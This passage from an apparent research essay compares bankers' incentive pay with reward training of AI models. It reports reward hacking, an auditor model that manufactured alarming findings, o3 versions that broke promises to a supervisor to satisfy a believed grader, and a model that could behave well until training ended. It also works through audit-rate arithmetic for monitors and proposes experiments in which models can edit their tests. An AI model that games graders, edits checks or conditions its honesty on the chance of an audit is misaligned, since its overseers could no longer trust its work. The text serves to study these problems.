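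The premise about proxies is the safest. Developers use human ratings, AI judges and automatic checks, which Wang and colleagues describe as ways of reducing a complicated aim to a simple score. Very different pieces of work can get the same score, much as a banker can earn the same commission on a sound loan as on a reckless one.

Developers' checks also miss violations, but for different reasons. A bank usually reviews a sample of files and misses violations in the rest. A developer can run an automatic monitor on every attempt the AI system makes, so the main danger is a kind of cheating that the monitor doesn't detect.

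The monitor may also have learned bad habits from its own rewards. Rosu and Wang (*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained a Claude model to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. When they rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, it learned to manufacture alarming ones. A bank that paid compliance staff for each violation they reported might have the same problem.

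The harm also comes at a different time relative to the rewards. Bankers deal with customers while their pay is at stake. Developers usually reward a model on practice tasks and then release it to work without rewards, so the training has to leave lasting habits. The banking studies provide little evidence on whether habits last after incentives end. The best field experiment could not show whether loan officers became careful again after the bank withdrew their bonuses.

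### Foresight and reinforcement

Evidence about bankers is hard to apply to AI systems mainly because the two respond to rewards differently. A loan officer thinks about the bonus before deciding on an application, whereas training strengthens whatever led to a high score. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* says that training favours a pattern of thinking to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) adds that selection acts only on what an agent does, whatever objectives its designers gave it.

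A reward can change a model that doesn't know the reward exists, whereas a bonus would not affect an employee who had never heard of it. Critics of treating rewards as pay start from this difference. Turner argued in 2022 that a model can keep earning high rewards without reasoning about rewards or even having a concept of them, and Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept a version of this argument in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

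Training is weaker than pay in one respect, because it can't reward an action the model never takes. A bank can announce a bonus for something none of its staff have ever done, and some of them will try it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models had to learn to switch tools when the usual one failed, for instance from a key to a hammer. When the switch made up 1 in 23 decisions in the text they had learned from, the models learned to make it in nine out of ten runs. When it was rare, training on outcomes cut the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards. A rare honest habit, such as admitting that a task is impossible, could disappear in the same way.

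Training can also strengthen behaviour that did nothing to earn the reward. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts begin with a compliment to the user. These attempts score 0.7 on average and the others 0.5, only because the model happens to be more thorough when it is being polite. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks changes of this kind in small language models using the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. If training makes attempts more common in proportion to their rewards, the equation's main term is

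change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

In the example this is 0.032/0.54, or about 0.06, so compliments rise from 20% to about 26% of attempts in one round. A banker can usually tell that a bonus was for the loans, not the small talk.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. (Apollo Research is an AI safety organisation, and the other authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.) *Physics of RL* suggests that one such pressure is variety in the training tasks. Working out what the grader will check helps on almost every task, while looking up a published fix helps only when one exists. In the toy mathematical model behind this hypothesis, enough variety can make reasoning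 about rewards dominant even if it starts out very rare. Training may therefore produce a model with foresight even when the training itself requires none.

### When does a model become more like a banker?

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which means working out what would earn a high reward and acting on it. The boat hacked its reward, but it had no concept of a reward and so wasn't seeking one. A model can also seek reward without hacking it, for example by leaving the tests alone only because it expects that a grader would catch any tampering. Such a model is much like a banker who follows the rules for fear of an audit.

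Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how strongly models act on their beliefs about graders. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

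| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise, believing the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The researchers taught models the grader's preference through training, because models that read it in their instructions may treat it as a test. They also gave the grader and the leadership opposite preferences, because a model that learns only the grader's preference may treat it as one that everyone shares.

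They found the same trend in trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions of o3 sided with the grader more often against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law, while their choices between those other authorities changed little. Models that had learned to hack rewards also responded more to the grader. On one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

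This is good evidence that some models act on rewards they foresee, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning always has this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no effect. Perhaps Olmo's training was too short or too narrow. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a developer would normally add before release.

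Even a reward-seeking model may not look as far ahead as a banker. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a reward-seeker as caring only about the reward for its current actions, so a threat to penalise a later version of it might have no effect. However, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that this Chinese model occasionally reasons, unprompted, that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers shared, whereas a banker is usually protecting a bonus. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also treats reward-seeking as just one of several motivations that training could favour.

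Evidence about bankers' incentives applies best to a model that has some information about how its grader works and changes its actions in response. Evidence about penalties that arrive years later applies only if the model also gives weight to what happens after the current task.

### Deferral and clawback

Bankers value deferred pay less because they have to wait for it. Ordinary AI training also often gives later rewards less weight, but it measures delay in steps within a task, not months, and the developer chooses the rate. If a developer waits three months to see whether a program breaks, the eventual score of 1 counts for as much as it would have on the first day. So a developer should get better information by waiting, without the fall in effort that Cole and colleagues found when they delayed loan officers' bonuses.

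Waiting causes other problems, though. The model has changed by the time the score arrives, so the old version's attempts are less useful for improving the new one. Rewarding later results can also reinforce the early steps of a harmful plan, which MONA is designed to prevent.

The nearest equivalent of clawback is to correct the scores of old attempts and train the model again. Suppose a developer discovers in October that the model cheated in many of its highest-scoring attempts in July. The developer can change those scores to zero, go back to the version of the model saved before July, and repeat the training. This can undo what the model learned from cheating, whereas a bank that reclaims a bonus can't undo the habits the bonus encouraged. The developer also doesn't have to go to court or recover money that may already have been spent.

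But clawback is supposed to work mainly as a threat, and the possibility of relabelling doesn't affect July's attempts unless it figured in the model's reasoning at the time. A developer has to look for old cheating to get any benefit from being able to correct it.

Both methods can also punish good decisions that turned out badly. In an example from *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), an agent gathers evidence about which cup hides an object. A judge who already knows the answer scores each step, penalising the agent for correctly believing that the object could still be under any cup and rewarding a lucky guess. The proposed alternative is to score each action against the best judgement the evidence allowed at that point. A remuneration committee that reviews a loan after a default may make the same mistake. A developer can reduce the problem by hiding the outcome from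 the judge, and a bank could do something similar by mixing sound loans into the files it reviews.

### Gateways, audits and smaller bonuses

A bank's conduct gateway usually covers a year's work, which allows for a few violations. A developer can instead score each attempt zero if it contains a violation. This should make the gateway work better than it did in the banking experiment.

The AI version of the gateway has a different weakness. A banker who fails the gateway still knows what passing would have paid, but if a model breaks a rule in every attempt at a problem, all the attempts score zero and the model learns nothing from them. The developer may therefore need to show the model some solutions that follow the rules before scoring it this way.

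The arithmetic of audit rates carries over more directly. Suppose cheating always passes the tests and earns 1, while honest attempts pass 60% of the time and so earn 0.6 on average. The developer catches a share q of the cheating and scores those attempts −L. Training stops favouring cheating when

q > 0.4 / (1 + L)

If the developer only removes the reward (L = 0), this requires catching 40% of the cheating. A penalty of 1 lowers that to 20%, and a penalty of 9 to 4%. A banker has to estimate the chance of getting caught, but a model doesn't, because training averages the rewards and penalties over many attempts. The penalty for a model can also be far larger than the original reward, because it isn't limited by personal wealth as a banker's is.

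However, if penalties are very large, false alarms can make honest attempts score worse than giving up. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts and the penalty is 9, an honest attempt scores 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 9, or −0.36 on average. Giving up immediately might score 0, so the model could learn to stop trying. Large penalties also don't deter a cheat that the monitor can't recognise, since q is zero for that cheat.

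A model can't leave for a competitor, so a developer doesn't have to offer anything like the pay rises that followed longer deferral in the UK. The closest a model comes to quitting is giving up. A training run also has no equivalent of careful and reckless employees choosing different banks.

Paying smaller bonuses has a less obvious counterpart. Halving all the scores may do nothing, because many training methods rescale them anyway. What matters is the size of the reward compared with whatever keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Wang and colleagues give a common formula from training on human preferences, in which the model maximises

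average reward − β · D

where D measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how much that movement costs. Suppose the starting model cheats in one attempt in 1,000, and cheating always earns 1 while honest work always earns 0.6. The policy that maximises this formula would cheat in about 75% of attempts if β is 0.05, but in only 5% if β is 0.1. Doubling β has the same effect as halving the reward. It also reduces how much the model learns from rewards in general, as a lower commission reduces honest sales.

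### A false match: pay relative to peers

In the Bank of England experiments, people took more risk when they had to outperform their peers. Many developers also score a model's attempts relative to one another, by subtracting the group's average score from each, but this doesn't encourage risk-taking.

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) gives the training update for a simple model with and without subtracting the group's average reward, A, from each attempt's reward, R. Each attempt moves the weights in proportion to R − A with the subtraction and in proportion to R without it.

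In standard training of this kind, each attempt has a direction, g, in which the weights would have to move to make that attempt more likely. Averaged over everything the model might do, g is zero, because the probabilities must always add up to 1. Subtracting a fixed number from every reward therefore makes no difference on average. The group's average isn't quite fixed, since it includes the attempt's own reward. Allowing for that, with G attempts in the group,

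average of (R − A) · g = (1 − 1/G) × average of R · g

With 16 attempts, the expected update has the same direction and is about 6% smaller.

Suppose a safe approach always scores 0.5, while a risky one has a 40% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0. If the model uses each approach half the time, a large group of attempts averages about 0.45.

| Scoring rule | Average for safe approach | Average for risky approach |
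|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Reward minus the group's average | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Reward minus the group's average, with negative scores set to zero | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Prize of 1 for the top score among ten, when the other nine play safe | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The last row resembles a contest between bankers in which finishing last is no worse than narrowly missing first place. Subtracting the average still counts a bad result in full, so the safe approach still does better. If a developer trains the model only on its above-average attempts, as in the third row, bad results no longer count and the comparison with bankers is fair.

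The result also depends on the training method. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching* (2026) proves that subtracting a baseline does change the update in reward-weighted regression, which trains an image generator to copy its own outputs, giving more weight to the better ones.

Many developers also divide by the spread of the group's scores. With pass-or-fail rewards, this only rescales the update for each question. But if rewards can take other values and each group contains two attempts, the higher-scoring attempt always gets 1 and the lower gets −1, however close their scores were. This real contest would favour a 60% chance of scoring 0.6 (and 0 otherwise) over a certain 0.5.

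Contests can still be useful. Rosu and Wang found that their auditor's rewards were harder to game when a judge compared two investigations instead of scoring each separately. To limit false alarms, they also had to include models with nothing hidden for the auditor to find.

### Three predictions to test

Fear of an audit can deter a banker before any check takes place. If models respond the same way, changing what a model believes about the audit rate should change how often it cheats, even without further rewards. Researchers could use Højmark and colleagues' method to teach one copy of a model that its grader checks 5% of attempts for cheating, and teach a second copy that the grader checks 90%. A third copy would learn that the grader checks 5% while some unrelated body checks 90%, in case any mention of checking makes a model more careful. All three would then attempt the same coding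 problems, with tests they could edit. If deterrence works, the copy that expects its grader to check 90% should cheat least, and the difference should be larger in versions from later in training. If beliefs make no difference but real penalties during training do, the model is learning from penalties without anticipating them.

The banking experiments also suggest that safeguards lose much of their effect when only very good results earn a reward. This should apply even to a model with no foresight, because training can't reinforce honest work that never reaches the target. Researchers could test this on problems where a model's honest code passes about 70% of the tests. The reward would be either the share of tests passed or a score of 1 for passing at least 90% and 0 otherwise. Researchers would train models on each reward with and without a penalty, which would give a score of −1 to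 any attempt caught editing the tests in a check of 20% of attempts. With the penalty, cheating that always passes when unchecked would earn 0.6 on average. Honest work would earn about 0.7 under the first reward but usually far less than 0.6 under the second, so the penalty should reduce cheating much more when there is no target.

A third experiment could separate the effect of delay from that of extra checking, which the studies of deferred pay combined in different ways. Researchers would apply scores either immediately or 500 training updates later, and check attempts either once, catching 20% of cheating, or four times independently, catching about 59%. If extra checks explain why deferral reduced misconduct, they should reduce cheating with or without the delay. Delay alone should have little effect on cheating, since the model has no preference for earlier rewards. The researchers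 would also need to train a model with delayed scores on problems where cheating is impossible, to measure how much learning from old attempts harms performance by itself.
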